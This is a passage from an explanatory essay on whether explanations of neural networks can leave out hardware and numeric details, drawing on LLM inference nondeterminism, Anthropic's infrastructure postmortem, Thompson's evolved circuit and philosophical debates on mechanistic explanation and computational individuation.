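In the 4-bit copy, the first two layers are unchanged, and h3 and h4 still store whether the last two inputs agree. But copying their values from one run into another never changes the output, which is always 0. The two-step algorithm predicts all 256 results of such interventions on the original network, but only 128 on the 4-bit copy. A researcher who published the algorithm after studying the original would therefore be wrong about the copy that people download.

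Whether a quantized network still works depends on how the format scales the weights and on the weights themselves, as well as on the number of bits. If the 4-bit format kept a separate scale for each unit in the second layer, −0.99 would be the largest weight in magnitude in its group, and the format could store it exactly. A network with −0.5 in place of −0.99 follows the same algorithm on inputs of 0s and 1s and still works after 4-bit rounding, so knowing the algorithm doesn't tell us whether a quantized copy will work. Rounding probably does less harm to larger networks, since each unit adds up many products whose rounding errors partly cancel.

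### Eighty replies to one question

A language model's network scores each possible next token, or piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the code chooses among them. At a temperature of 0, the code always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should get the same reply every time.

The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Its engineers asked Qwen3-235B, a large language model with public weights, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one occurred 78 times. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

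Both continuations are true, and the model must have scored them almost equally, so a tiny difference in rounding could change which one ranks first. The new words then become part of the input for everything that follows, and the replies diverge.

The rounding differs because the order of the additions differs. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Going from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. The next two 4s are rounded away too, so the total is 1,000. Now suppose two processor cores share the work. One adds 1,000 and 4 and gets 1,000, and the other adds 4 and 4 and gets 8. Adding those results gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The exact total is 1,012. With eight numbers of very different sizes, the engineers got 102 different totals by shuffling the order.

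Thinking Machines found that unpredictable finishing times among the cores of a graphics chip (GPU) are not the reason the order is random, though many people assume they are. Repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU gives results identical to the last bit, and a pass through a language model normally involves no operation in which the finishing order matters.

A server groups requests from different users into a batch and runs them together, and the size of the batch varies. In a large batch, each core computes whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the program splits single sums between several cores, which changes the order of the additions. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the rounding in the calculations for each reply. Someone who knew every request on the server could predict the output exactly, but a single user can't see the other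 requests, so the replies seem to vary at random.

The way a server divides one conversation can also matter. Suppose a program adds numbers in blocks of 32. A text of 128 tokens fills four blocks. If the server has already processed 80 tokens and 48 new ones arrive, a program that handles the two parts separately needs three blocks for the old tokens and two for the new, so the additions fall into five groups instead of four.

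The engineers tested their diagnosis by rewriting the programs so that the grouping never depended on the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical. The rewritten programs were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies on a smaller model.

The effect can be more serious than a harmless choice between "Queens" and "New York City". According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the batch size, number of GPUs or GPU version can significantly change what a model writes. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Small rounding differences early in that chain can change the rest of it and affect how often the model is right.

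Rounding can also affect which weights a model ends up with. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. The simplest version assumes that the model being trained is the same one that wrote the answers. But if writing and training run on different software, they round differently, and the same weights behave as two slightly different models. When Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems and ignored this mismatch, the model's scores collapsed partway through. In two separate runs, the engineers corrected for the mismatch statistically or made the two calculations agree bit for bit, and training went smoothly both times. They report only one run of each kind, so a collapse may not be the usual outcome.

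### Three faults in the servers that run Claude

Mistakes in the software that runs a model can degrade its answers much more than a change in the order of additions. Users began to complain in August 2025 that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic attributes this to three faults in its infrastructure, which runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

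From 5 August, one fault sent about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Users affected once tended to be affected again, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Anthropic doesn't explain why these servers gave worse answers, so this fault is weaker evidence than the other two that the same weights can behave differently.

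On 25 August, engineers also deployed a wrong setting to the TPU servers. A shortcut meant to save time then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit. An English reply might contain a Thai greeting, or a piece of code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The remaining fault came from a mismatch between number formats. Claude calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens in a 16-bit format, but the part of the TPU that processes them is built for 32 bits. The compiler, a program that translates the engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed and left others at 16. The steps then produced different results for which token was most likely, and sometimes that token was dropped from consideration.

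Suppose, for example, that the most likely token has a probability of 0.4006. One step rounds to three digits and records the highest probability as 0.401. A more precise step then keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that value. Because 0.4006 is less than 0.401, this step discards the most likely token.

Anthropic's engineers noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took the workaround out, not knowing that it had been hiding an error in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. This method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The error also depended on which operations ran before or after the method and on whether debugging tools were on. The same code worked correctly on CPUs. The engineers replaced the fast method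 with an exact one.

The company's tests didn't pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Studying the weights would not have helped either, since researchers could have understood perfectly how Claude writes English without knowing where the Thai was coming from.

### A linear network that wasn't linear

In the examples so far, rounding interfered with what the weights were supposed to do. A network can also learn to rely on rounding.

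A layer is linear if each of its outputs is a weighted sum of its inputs, perhaps with a fixed offset. In exact arithmetic, a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. This is why engineers put a nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers. Without one, a network can't represent a staircase light controlled by two switches, where flipping either switch turns the light on and flipping both leaves it off. If each switch alone raises the output from 0 to 1, both together raise it to 2 instead of returning it to 0.

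OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network that had no such rule and still did more than compute weighted sums. It used the smallest numbers a computer can store. In the common 32-bit format, the smallest ordinary positive number is 2 to the power −126, roughly a decimal point followed by 37 zeros and a 1. The software OpenAI used turned most results smaller than this into 0.

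If m is that smallest number, a result of 0.6m becomes 0, but a result of 1.2m stays as it is. Doubling the input no longer doubles the output, so the calculation isn't linear. The order of additions also matters. The exact sum of 2.5m, −1.6m and m is 1.9m. Adding the first two gives 0.9m, which becomes 0, and adding m then gives m. Adding the last two first gives −0.6m, which becomes 0, and adding 2.5m then gives 2.5m.

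OpenAI trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, using 784 inputs and two middle layers of 512 units, with no nonlinear function between the layers. The code divided the activations by 2 to the power 125 to keep them close to m. Backpropagation, the usual training method, can't take advantage of the cut-off because it calculates how to change each weight as if the arithmetic were exact. A linear network trained this way got 92% of new images right. Evolution strategies, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards the ones that help, doesn't assume exact arithmetic, and it reached 96.7%.

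Multiplying out this network's weights on paper gives a single linear layer, which would classify the images differently from the network that OpenAI ran. To explain the real network, we also need the rule that very small results become 0. A careful reader of the code would at least wonder why it divides by such an enormous number.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

The cut-off at m is part of the software's definition, so anyone can look it up. Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit that relied on physical effects no manual describes.

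Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a chip that a computer can reconfigure. Each cell can act as any two-input logic gate and connects to its four neighbours. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. There, 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and where it sent its signals, much as weights determine what the units of a network do.

The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by settling at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible because the circuit had no clock, and its cells react within a few billionths of a second, while the cycles of the tones last about 100,000 times as long.

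Thompson left the design to artificial evolution. A program started with 50 random lists of bits. It loaded each list onto the real chip, fed in ten half-second audio bursts and scored how well the output separated the tones. It then made 50 new lists, mostly by recombining the better ones and changing a few bits at random. After about 4,100 rounds the best circuit made no mistakes that Thompson could see. The whole experiment ran for 5,000 rounds and took two to three weeks.

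To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many of them as he could at a constant value without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could influence the output, but the circuit got worse when he held them constant. One was essential even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggests that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing current in one component disturbs another nearby.

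The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked over the ten-degree range in which it had evolved, centred on about 31°C. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for one tone started to flicker. The output for the other tone flickered when he cooled the chip to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

Loading the same 1,800 bits onto a different part of the same chip lowered the best circuit's score by about 7%. After another 100 rounds of evolution there, the circuit performed perfectly again. Later attempts to reproduce it in simulation or with separate chips failed.

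Chip designers normally prevent all this by relying only on voltages close to those labelled 0 and 1, and using a clock to keep the gates in step. The evolved circuit followed neither convention, because its score depended only on its output. Evolution used the gates as groups of transistors, making use of whatever those transistors happened to do when connected that way, rather than using the gates to "do" logic, as Thompson puts it.

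### Run transparency

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026), a chapter on explainable AI, describes the three kinds of transparency that the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished in 2020. Structural transparency is understanding how a program's code carries out its algorithm. Algorithmic transparency is understanding the high-level rules that the program as a whole follows. Run transparency, which would have helped in these cases, is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with a particular input, including what the hardware did.

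Rabiza argues for explaining neural networks mechanistically, but concedes that such explanations typically don't provide run transparency. They describe a mathematical model of the network, so they tend to miss the effects of interactions between software and hardware, unexpected kinds of input, and the compiler's translation of code into machine instructions. For example, a compiler's choices made Claude lose its most likely tokens, and the 80 accounts of Feynman came from software that divided up its sums to suit the chip.

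Rabiza doesn't think this is much of a loss for most purposes. The computation in a neural network is medium independent, so different physical materials can carry it out as long as they keep the digits distinct. Researchers who want to check or improve a model can therefore usually leave out the physical details. He makes exceptions for cases where the hardware affects performance, such as a large language model on a smartphone or a self-driving car whose processor is inadequate for recognising images.

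Rabiza's examples suggest hardware that is too weak for its task. The servers that ran Claude and Qwen were powerful enough, yet the models' replies still depended on details of the run, so the exceptions are broader than those examples suggest. But the list of things that mechanistic explanations miss does not distinguish effects that are computations from effects that are not.

### Which of these effects are computations?

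To tell them apart, we can ask whether somebody with pencil and paper could get the same result as the machine, given the weights, the input and a complete list of the steps and rounding rules. The calculation above did this for the 4-bit network. Reproducing the Feynman replies would take a very long time, but somebody who knew how the server had split up its sums could get every digit right. The calculation would not involve the chip's temperature or material.

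| Case | What we need besides the weights, architecture and input | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit copy of the four-input network | The rounding rule for the weights | Computational |
| 80 replies at temperature 0 | The order of the additions, which depends on the batch | Computational |
| Claude's missing tokens | Which steps ran in 16 bits and which in 32 | Computational |
| Wrong results from the fast method | What the compiler did with the code | Probably computational |
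| "Linear" digit recogniser | The rule that very small results become 0 | Computational |
| Thompson's circuit | Temperature and electrical effects between cells | Physical |

The error in the fast method is the hardest to classify as a hardware or software fault. Anthropic's engineers triggered it with a short program, which they sent to the people who had developed the method. This points to a mistake in the instructions, though Anthropic doesn't say exactly what the mistake was. Such a mistake could also explain why the error vanished when somebody switched on a debugging tool, since a compiler may well produce different instructions when the surrounding code changes.

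The computational cases all follow rules for handling digits, one level below what interpretability researchers usually study. A researcher who has explained a network as a set of exact sums can add these rules to the explanation without learning any physics. To explain the Feynman replies, the researcher would also have to know how busy the server was. This is a fact about the network's surroundings, and it mattered only because the software used it to decide how to group the sums.

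A physical fault in an ordinary chip needs both kinds of explanation. Suppose a worn-out memory cell flips one bit in the 8-bit copy of the four-input network. The format stores the weight 1 as the integer 127, which is 01111111 in the usual binary notation. Flipping the first bit gives 11111111, which stands for the integer −1, so the weight falls from 1 to about −0.008. If this happens to the weight from k1 to the output, the network wrongly answers "alike" on the 4 of 16 inputs where the first pair disagrees and the second agrees. If it happens instead to the weight from k3, all 16 answers stay correct.

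Once we know which bit flipped, we can work out these consequences on paper, but to explain why it flipped we have to look at heat, electric charge or the age of the chip. We can separate the two questions because everything that happens after the flip depends only on the new digits, not on what caused them.

Thompson's circuit can't be divided up like this. We can say that it tells two tones apart, but the explanation of how it does so goes almost straight to transistors and voltages, with no complete layer of digits and rules in between. A neural network on a digital chip has such a layer because engineers worked hard to build one. If they trained a network directly on analogue hardware, where activations are physical quantities such as currents, the network could come to depend on the quirks of one particular chip. The same weights might then produce different behaviour on a second chip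 of the same model, and no list of rounding rules would explain the difference.

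## When may an explanation leave a level out?

Most explanations of a language model's behaviour leave out the order in which the chip adds numbers, usually without losing anything. But the order can change a reply, as it did with the 80 accounts of Richard Feynman's life, so leaving it out is sometimes a mistake. Since about 2011, philosophers of neuroscience have had a similar dispute over whether a model of the brain should describe molecules, whole cells, or neither.

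### Is more detail always better?

In 2011 the philosopher David Kaplan proposed that a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts of the mechanism behind that phenomenon and the relations between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. He also defended this requirement with Carl Craver.

Brun, Konsman and Polger (2024), in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, illustrate this with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for how a nerve cell's membrane lets through more or less sodium and potassium. Craver argued that the equations only summarised data, and that biologists had no explanation until they discovered the membrane channels that the variables stood for.

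The requirement makes sense for artificial networks too. The rule "answer 1 if an even number of inputs are 1" predicts every answer the four-input network gives, but no unit in that network counts the 1s. The two-step algorithm, which first checks each pair, meets the requirement because h1 and h2 together stand for its variable B1.

Mazviita Chirimuuta objected in 2014 that Kaplan and Craver were committed to the principle "the more details the better". If a model explains because it matches the parts of a mechanism, then matching more parts should make it explain more, and the best model of a brain would include every molecule. But neuroscientists sometimes explain why many neural circuits perform the same calculation by showing that it is the most efficient way to do the job. Different mechanisms can carry out that calculation, so describing one circuit's molecules wouldn't improve the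 explanation. Hochstein cites Philippe Huneman's argument that adding the underlying mechanisms to a model of a network's overall shape even makes it explain less.

Craver and Kaplan replied in 2020 that they had meant relevant detail. Describing more of the features that matter to the phenomenon improves an explanation, but adding other true facts does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver also accepts that a complete explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons for leaving things out.

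This is a reasonable answer to the charge about molecules, but it doesn't help much until we can tell which details are relevant. Mechanists' one general answer for computers is that the material is irrelevant.

### Leaving out the material

A computation is medium independent, meaning that machines made of different materials can carry it out. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, explains the idea with two of Piccinini's examples. A mousetrap can use a spring, a laser detector that drops a cage, or a cloth-covered hole baited with cheese, but it always has to act on a mouse. A device that raises one number to the power of another is less restricted, because its inputs and outputs can be voltages, beads or anything else with enough distinct states to stand for the numbers.

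Critics think that computational explanations pose a dilemma for mechanists. Mechanists say that an explanation has to describe the parts of a mechanism, and that an account that omits some of them is only a sketch. A computational explanation that leaves out the material therefore looks like a sketch, but one that includes the silicon and the voltages no longer applies to machines made of anything else.

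Fuentes distinguishes two ways an explanation can leave things out. It can stop at some level and ignore the parts of the parts, or it can ignore some features of the parts at that level. A wiring diagram of a brain does the second, since it shows which neurons connect to which but omits their size and shape. A computational explanation does too, keeping only the features shared by all systems that carry out the computation. In digital computers, the shared parts are logic gates. An AND gate made of transistors and one made of electrical relays work by different physics, but each outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1.

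On this view the explanation has no gaps, because each of its steps must match a step performed by some part of every machine that carries out the computation. A recipe doesn't meet this condition, because one cook performs all the steps and listing them doesn't divide the cook into parts.

One critic, Corey Maley, points out that a cylinder lock responds only to the key's shape, not its material, so locks might count as computers too. He adds that if mechanists exclude locks by requiring rules already specified as medium independent, they may exclude brains as well. This is a difficulty for neuroscience, but it matters less for artificial networks on digital chips, which clearly process digits by rules.

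Medium independence allows us to leave out the silicon and its temperature, but not the rounding, because rounding is itself a rule for handling digits. We need a different test to decide whether an explanation needs the number format.

### A test for omitting detail

Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, provides one. Suppose a pigeon pecks at any red target. If we want to know why it pecked, and the target was red, it makes no difference whether the shade was scarlet. The shade is not irrelevant altogether, because changing a scarlet target to a green one would stop the pecking. It is irrelevant once we have fixed that the target is red. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance, and we can turn it into a procedure:

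1. Decide which outcome needs explaining.
2. Choose some higher-level variables, and check that changing them can change the outcome.
3. Hold those variables fixed and change the lower-level details in every way that leaves them as they are.
4. If the outcome stays the same, the explanation may omit those details.

An explanation may leave out low-level details only if all, or nearly all, of the low-level arrangements that produce the same higher-level value also lead to the same outcome. "Nearly" is needed for cases like gases. Once we know a gas's temperature and the other large-scale quantities, almost any arrangement of its molecules gives the same pressure, but a few very unusual arrangements would not. Woodward accepts that few real cases meet this condition perfectly.

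Whether an explanation may leave out a detail doesn't depend on whether the detail concerns a small part of a larger thing. Woodward's *Downward Causation and Levels* gives the example of a molecule, which contains nuclei and electrons. Chemists can ignore the forces inside a nucleus once they know its mass and charge, but they can't ignore how the molecule's electrons behave.

In the four-input network, once we fix B1 at "the first pair disagrees", it makes no difference at all to the output which of the two inputs was the 1, so an explanation of why the network answered "alike" may omit that detail.

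The number format passes the test only over a certain range of precisions, since the 8-bit copy gives the same answers as the original and the 4-bit copy does not. The result also depends on the question, because an explanation of how the network stores whether the last two inputs agree may leave out the format even for the 4-bit copy, which stores this in the same way as the original.

### One prompt, two questions

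We can ask two different questions about the 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt.

The first question is why the model responds to the prompt with that particular account of Feynman. All the replies opened with the same words, so once the weights, architecture and prompt were fixed, the order of the additions made no difference to that opening. The explanation may leave out that order and concentrate on how the network gets from a name to facts about a person.

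The second question is why one reply continued with "Queens, New York" and another with "New York City". The weights can't explain this difference, because they were the same in both runs. The order of the additions differed, so an explanation has to include it. To explain why the order changed, we also have to include the number of other requests on the server.

A complete answer to the second question still needs the weights, which made the two continuations close enough for rounding to determine which one was produced. Woodward expects such mixed explanations to be common, and thinks that many psychological explanations would improve if they included some facts about neurons. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his test, also allows for mixed explanations, because it treats independence from a lower level as partial. Here the rounding matters, but the chip's temperature doesn't, as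 long as the digits are correct.

| What we want to explain | What we hold fixed | What we change | Does the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening of the Feynman reply | Weights, architecture, prompt | Order of additions | No, in 1,000 runs |
| The choice between "Queens" and "New York City" | Weights, architecture, prompt | Order of additions | Yes |
| The same choice | The above and the order of additions | Temperature of a working chip | No |
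| Which tone Thompson's evolved circuit reports | The 1,800 bits that configure the chip | Temperature of the chip | Yes |

Hardware can affect the general kind of answer a model gives, as well as the exact words. For example, a faulty shortcut in Claude's servers put Thai into English replies, and rounding can change how often a reasoning model gets its answers right. So a researcher who explains why a model refuses certain requests should run the same weights in another number format and at another batch size, and check whether the refusal rate changes. If it stays the same, the explanation can leave those details out. A test with one prompt on one server setup is weak evidence for leaving them out in general.

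### Which parts, and how far down?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no principled way of choosing the parts or the level. Her example is a nerve cell that releases signalling chemicals when it is exposed to them. The textbook explanation involves channels, sodium and changes in voltage. She compares it with a model that divides the cell into four chunks of about equal length. The chemicals change the state of the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases more chemicals. This model is true, and its chunks are organised parts that affect one another, but it is a very poor explanation.

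Craver's test for whether something is a component of a mechanism doesn't exclude the quarters of the cell. The test requires that changing the part can change what the whole does, and that activating the whole can change the part. Each quarter meets both conditions. Franklin-Hall finds that the quarters can also meet other standards, such as being detectable with different instruments and having stable properties. We could similarly cut a 40-layer language model into four blocks of ten. Altering any block alters the answer, and a new prompt alters the activations in every block, but we wouldn't learn much from a diagram of the four blocks.

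The choice of level has the same problem. Mechanists usually recommend describing a system in terms of its immediate components, one level down. If they can't say what a component is, they can't say what one level down is either. They also need a reason to stop there. If looking inside a system improves an explanation, looking inside its parts should improve it further, and so on down to physics. Franklin-Hall doesn't think we can settle this by copying scientists' habits, which she compares to defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognise as one.

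The omission test is the best answer to the question of where an explanation can stop. For a given outcome, we can stop going down levels when further detail makes no difference. The test doesn't rule out quarter-neurons, though, because once the state of the last quarter is fixed, finer detail may make no difference to whether the cell releases its chemicals.

Woodward can appeal against those to another of his standards, that a better explanation answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. We can use the textbook account to predict what would happen if somebody removed the sodium from the surrounding fluid or blocked the calcium channels, but the model with four quarters has no variables for either.

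Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that this standard always favours more detail, because a microscopic explanation describes more of what the outcome depends on and so can answer more of these questions. Woodward replies that finer details add nothing to what we can say about the outcome when they are conditionally irrelevant. He also counts only explanations that somebody has worked out. In the mid-1950s, for example, Feynman said he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory that governs electrons and presumably implies it. Physicists got an explanation when Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer showed what superconductivity depends on.

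Woodward admits that his answer makes the choice of level depend partly on what people can calculate. But whether a detail makes a difference to a given outcome doesn't depend on people's abilities or interests. He claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than a worked-out microscopic one would be.

The choice of parts is less settled. Two ways of dividing up a system may each let us answer questions that the other doesn't, and Woodward gives no common scale for counting those questions. Researchers face this problem when they choose whether to divide a neural network into single weights, attention heads or components that add up to the weights. They can compare how many interventions each choice lets them predict, but the comparison depends on which interventions they care about. Franklin-Hall doesn't conclude that mechanists are wrong, only that their account is incomplete.

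### A chip with every transistor on record

More complete data would not necessarily help with choosing the parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502, which ran early home computers and games consoles from the 1970s onwards. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, so they could record every one at every moment. No neuroscientist has data like that about a brain. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

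They first removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference to any game, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three. Some of the rest were necessary for only one game, which a careless researcher could mistake for evidence that a transistor is specialized for a game such as Donkey Kong. Each transistor helps to do something simple, such as adding two digits, and a game fails if it needs that operation when it starts.

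The 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing are no easier to interpret. A part may look useless only because the researcher chose inputs that don't require it. For example, k3 and k4 would look useless in the four-input network if we tested only 0s and 1s.

Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to a certain image. They found a few whose activity was strongly related to the brightness, although these transistors had no direct role in setting it. A statistical search for patterns across all the transistors picked out some real signals, including the chip's clock. None of the methods produced a textbook-style account, with registers that hold numbers, a circuit that adds them and another that decodes instructions.

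That textbook account would pass the omission test. Once we know the current instruction and the contents of the registers and memory, the exact behavior of each transistor in a working chip makes no difference to the result. So good higher-level variables existed, but the analyses didn't reveal them, even though the researchers had all the low-level data. The omission test doesn't find variables either, because it can only check the ones that somebody proposes.

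The study leaves open the possibility that someone could work out the higher level from the lower one. Engineers can trace a circuit diagram and recognise an adder, because they know what adders look like. The three whole games were also a poor choice of behaviours, since each uses many of the chip's operations at once. Simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers, would have given the same methods a better chance. Interpretability researchers often use simple tasks, but they also remove parts one at a time and test the model on a small range of prompts. If removing an attention head spoils only a model's answers about sport, the head may still do something more general that the other prompts in the test didn't require.

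## Do a network's surroundings decide what it computes?

An engineer who labels part of a chip as an AND gate relies on a convention, usually that a high voltage stands for 1 and a low one for 0. Under the opposite convention, the same part is an OR gate. The transistors work the same way in either case, so what the part computes seems to depend on something outside it. Computational externalism is the view that what a system computes depends partly on its surroundings. The paper *Miscomputing Individualistically* describes externalism as the dominant position but defends the opposite view, computational individualism, on which physically identical systems always perform the same computations, whatever larger system they belong to.

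The dispute is about what counts as the computation, not about what causes the output. Both sides agree that changing how we interpret a voltage doesn't change the voltage itself. But if externalists are right, two copies of a neural network could compute different functions even with identical weights and activations. A researcher who studied only the network would not know which function each copy computed.

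### One circuit, several functions

The philosopher Mark Sprevak describes a gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1 and 0 volts for 0, the gate computes AND, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 5 volts stands for 0 and 0 volts for 1, the same gate computes OR, because the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0.

In 2001, Oron Shagrir described a harder case in which we also have to decide which voltages count as the same digit. Two gates, A and B, receive the same pair of inputs. Each responds differently to low voltages (below 2.5 volts), middle ones (2.5 to 5) and high ones (5 to 10). The order of the inputs makes no difference.

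| Inputs | Gate A's output | Gate B's output |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | low |
| low, middle | middle | middle |
| middle, middle | middle | middle |
| low, high | middle | high |
| middle, high | middle | high |
| high, high | high | middle |

Suppose we draw the line between 0 and 1 at 2.5 volts, so that middle and high both count as 1. Each gate then outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0, so both compute OR. If we instead draw the line at 5 volts, only high counts as 1. Gate A then outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. Gate B outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, so it computes XOR.

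With the line at 5 volts, the pair can add two binary digits, because B gives the last digit of the sum and A gives the carry (1 + 1 is 10 in binary). With the line at 2.5 volts, both gates give the same output. Dewhurst (2016) points out in *Individuation Without Representation* that swapping the labels 0 and 1 gives two more readings. Both gates then compute AND with the line at 2.5 volts, while A computes OR and B computes XNOR with the line at 5.

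The first middle unit of the staircase network was similarly ambiguous, but the rest of the network resolved the ambiguity. Shagrir's gates have no surrounding network to resolve theirs.

### The aircraft marshaller

Harbecke and Shagrir's *The Role of the Environment in Computational Explanations* describes an aircraft marshaller who signals to pilots from the ground with his arms. The control tower sends beeps to his headphones, and he raises one arm for a beep in one ear and both arms for beeps in both. At a commercial airport, pilots move forward only when both his arms are up. He sometimes also works on an aircraft carrier, where a raised arm warns helicopter pilots that a wheel is not properly out. They take off again whether he raises one arm or two.

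| Beeps | Arms raised | Do pilots at the airport move? | Do pilots on the carrier take off again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | no | no |
| one ear | one | no | yes |
| both ears | both | yes | yes |

According to Harbecke and Shagrir, the marshaller computes AND at the airport and OR on the carrier, although he hears the same beeps and makes the same movements in both places. They conclude that a system's surroundings help determine which computation it performs, and the relevant surroundings can lie well beyond its inputs and outputs.

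One could object that the marshaller computes neither function. He raises as many arms as he hears beeps, so he passes on a number, and the pilots turn it into AND or OR by how they respond. This description fits both jobs. We can also describe Shagrir's gates with three values instead of two, and then we don't need a line between 0 and 1. But this doesn't work for Sprevak's gate, which has only two voltages. We can't find out which of them stands for 1, no matter how closely we examine the gate.

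### Is the inside enough?

Dewhurst accepts that the inside of a gate doesn't tell us whether it is AND or OR, but he denies that this matters for computation, because he thinks we identify a computation by its input and output voltages. Sprevak's gate has a mirror image, which outputs 0 volts if both inputs are 0 volts, and 5 volts otherwise. Either gate could serve as an AND gate in a suitable machine, but if we put both in one machine, we can tell them apart by measuring voltages. Whether a gate is AND or OR is a further question about logic, and Dewhurst allows that the answer depends on context.

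This separation helps anyone trying to explain meaning through computation. If the meanings of a brain's states help determine which computation the brain performs, and that computation helps determine what the states mean, the explanation is circular. Dewhurst avoids this circularity because, on his account, computations don't depend on meaning.

Dewhurst's account has some odd consequences. Shagrir's pair of gates and an ordinary two-voltage pair can both add, but they perform different computations on this account because one pair has three kinds of digit and the other has two. Since no two chips have exactly the same physical structure, it might even follow that no two systems ever perform the same computation. Dewhurst says he is unsure how best to reply. He could let experts decide that voltage is relevant and temperature is not, or he could accept the consequence.

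Dimitri Coelho Mollo has a way to avoid it, which Fresco and Miłkowski mention in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*. He counts two voltages as the same digit if the device responds to them alike. The computation then depends on how many such groups there are and which groups of inputs lead to which groups of outputs. An electrical gate and one that runs on water pressure can therefore perform the same computation. In *Against Computational Perspectivalism*, Coelho Mollo also rejects the idea that what a system computes depends partly on the explainer's perspective.

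Miłkowski's own proposal, with Nir Fresco, is similar. Two devices perform the same computation if they process the same number of different digits, have the same number of processing units and relate inputs to outputs in the same way. A difference of a hundredth of a volt doesn't matter, and the devices don't need to have interchangeable parts. The IBM 709 and IBM 7090, for example, had exactly the same logic diagrams, but the 709 was made of tubes and the 7090 of transistors.

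These tests still don't settle whether Sprevak's gate is AND or OR, so Fresco and Miłkowski look outside the gate. They say that whether a device is an AND gate depends at least partly on how the system containing it uses it. Harbecke and Shagrir had grouped Miłkowski's 2013 book with the view that surroundings at most help to specify what needs explaining. In the paper with Fresco, surroundings also help determine what the gate computes, but the only surroundings required are the system that uses the gate's output.

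In *Computation without Representation*, Gualtiero Piccinini (2008) holds that a computation depends on a mechanism's functional properties and not on meaning. To find those properties, we may need to know how the mechanism interacts with its immediate surroundings. He compares this to a plant, which absorbs many kinds of radiation, though only some frequencies help to produce photosynthesis. Someone who looked only inside the plant might not be able to tell which events matter. The surroundings he considers extend only to a computer's input and output devices, or to a nervous system's sense receptors and muscle fibres.

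The marshaller is a counterexample to this, because his ears and arms do the same things at the airport and on the carrier. Harbecke and Shagrir add the case of a robot arm controlled by Shagrir's gate A. The arm rises by less than 45 degrees for a low voltage, by 45 to 90 degrees for a middle one and by more than 90 degrees for a high one. If the people using the robot count only a rise of more than 90 degrees as a movement, the gate has two possible outputs and computes AND. If they also count a smaller rise as "little movement", the gate has three possible outputs, even though the arm moves the same way.

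Piccinini could extend the boundary and count the pilots as the marshaller's output device, but then he would need a reason to stop at the pilots, and his view would begin to look like externalism. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, by Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, accepts that we sometimes have to look further out. It holds that a system actually computes only in a functional context, meaning a setting in which it has a job to do. On this account, distant surroundings can determine which computation a system performs, and the explanation need not appeal to meaning.

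### Performing every computation at once

Perhaps we don't have to choose one function, because Shagrir's gates could compute every function on the list at the same time, just as someone who walks to work also wears out her shoes. Harbecke and Shagrir think this reply has three problems.

- It doesn't match how scientists or anybody else talks. We say that a cashier adds, not that he adds and performs several incompatible operations.
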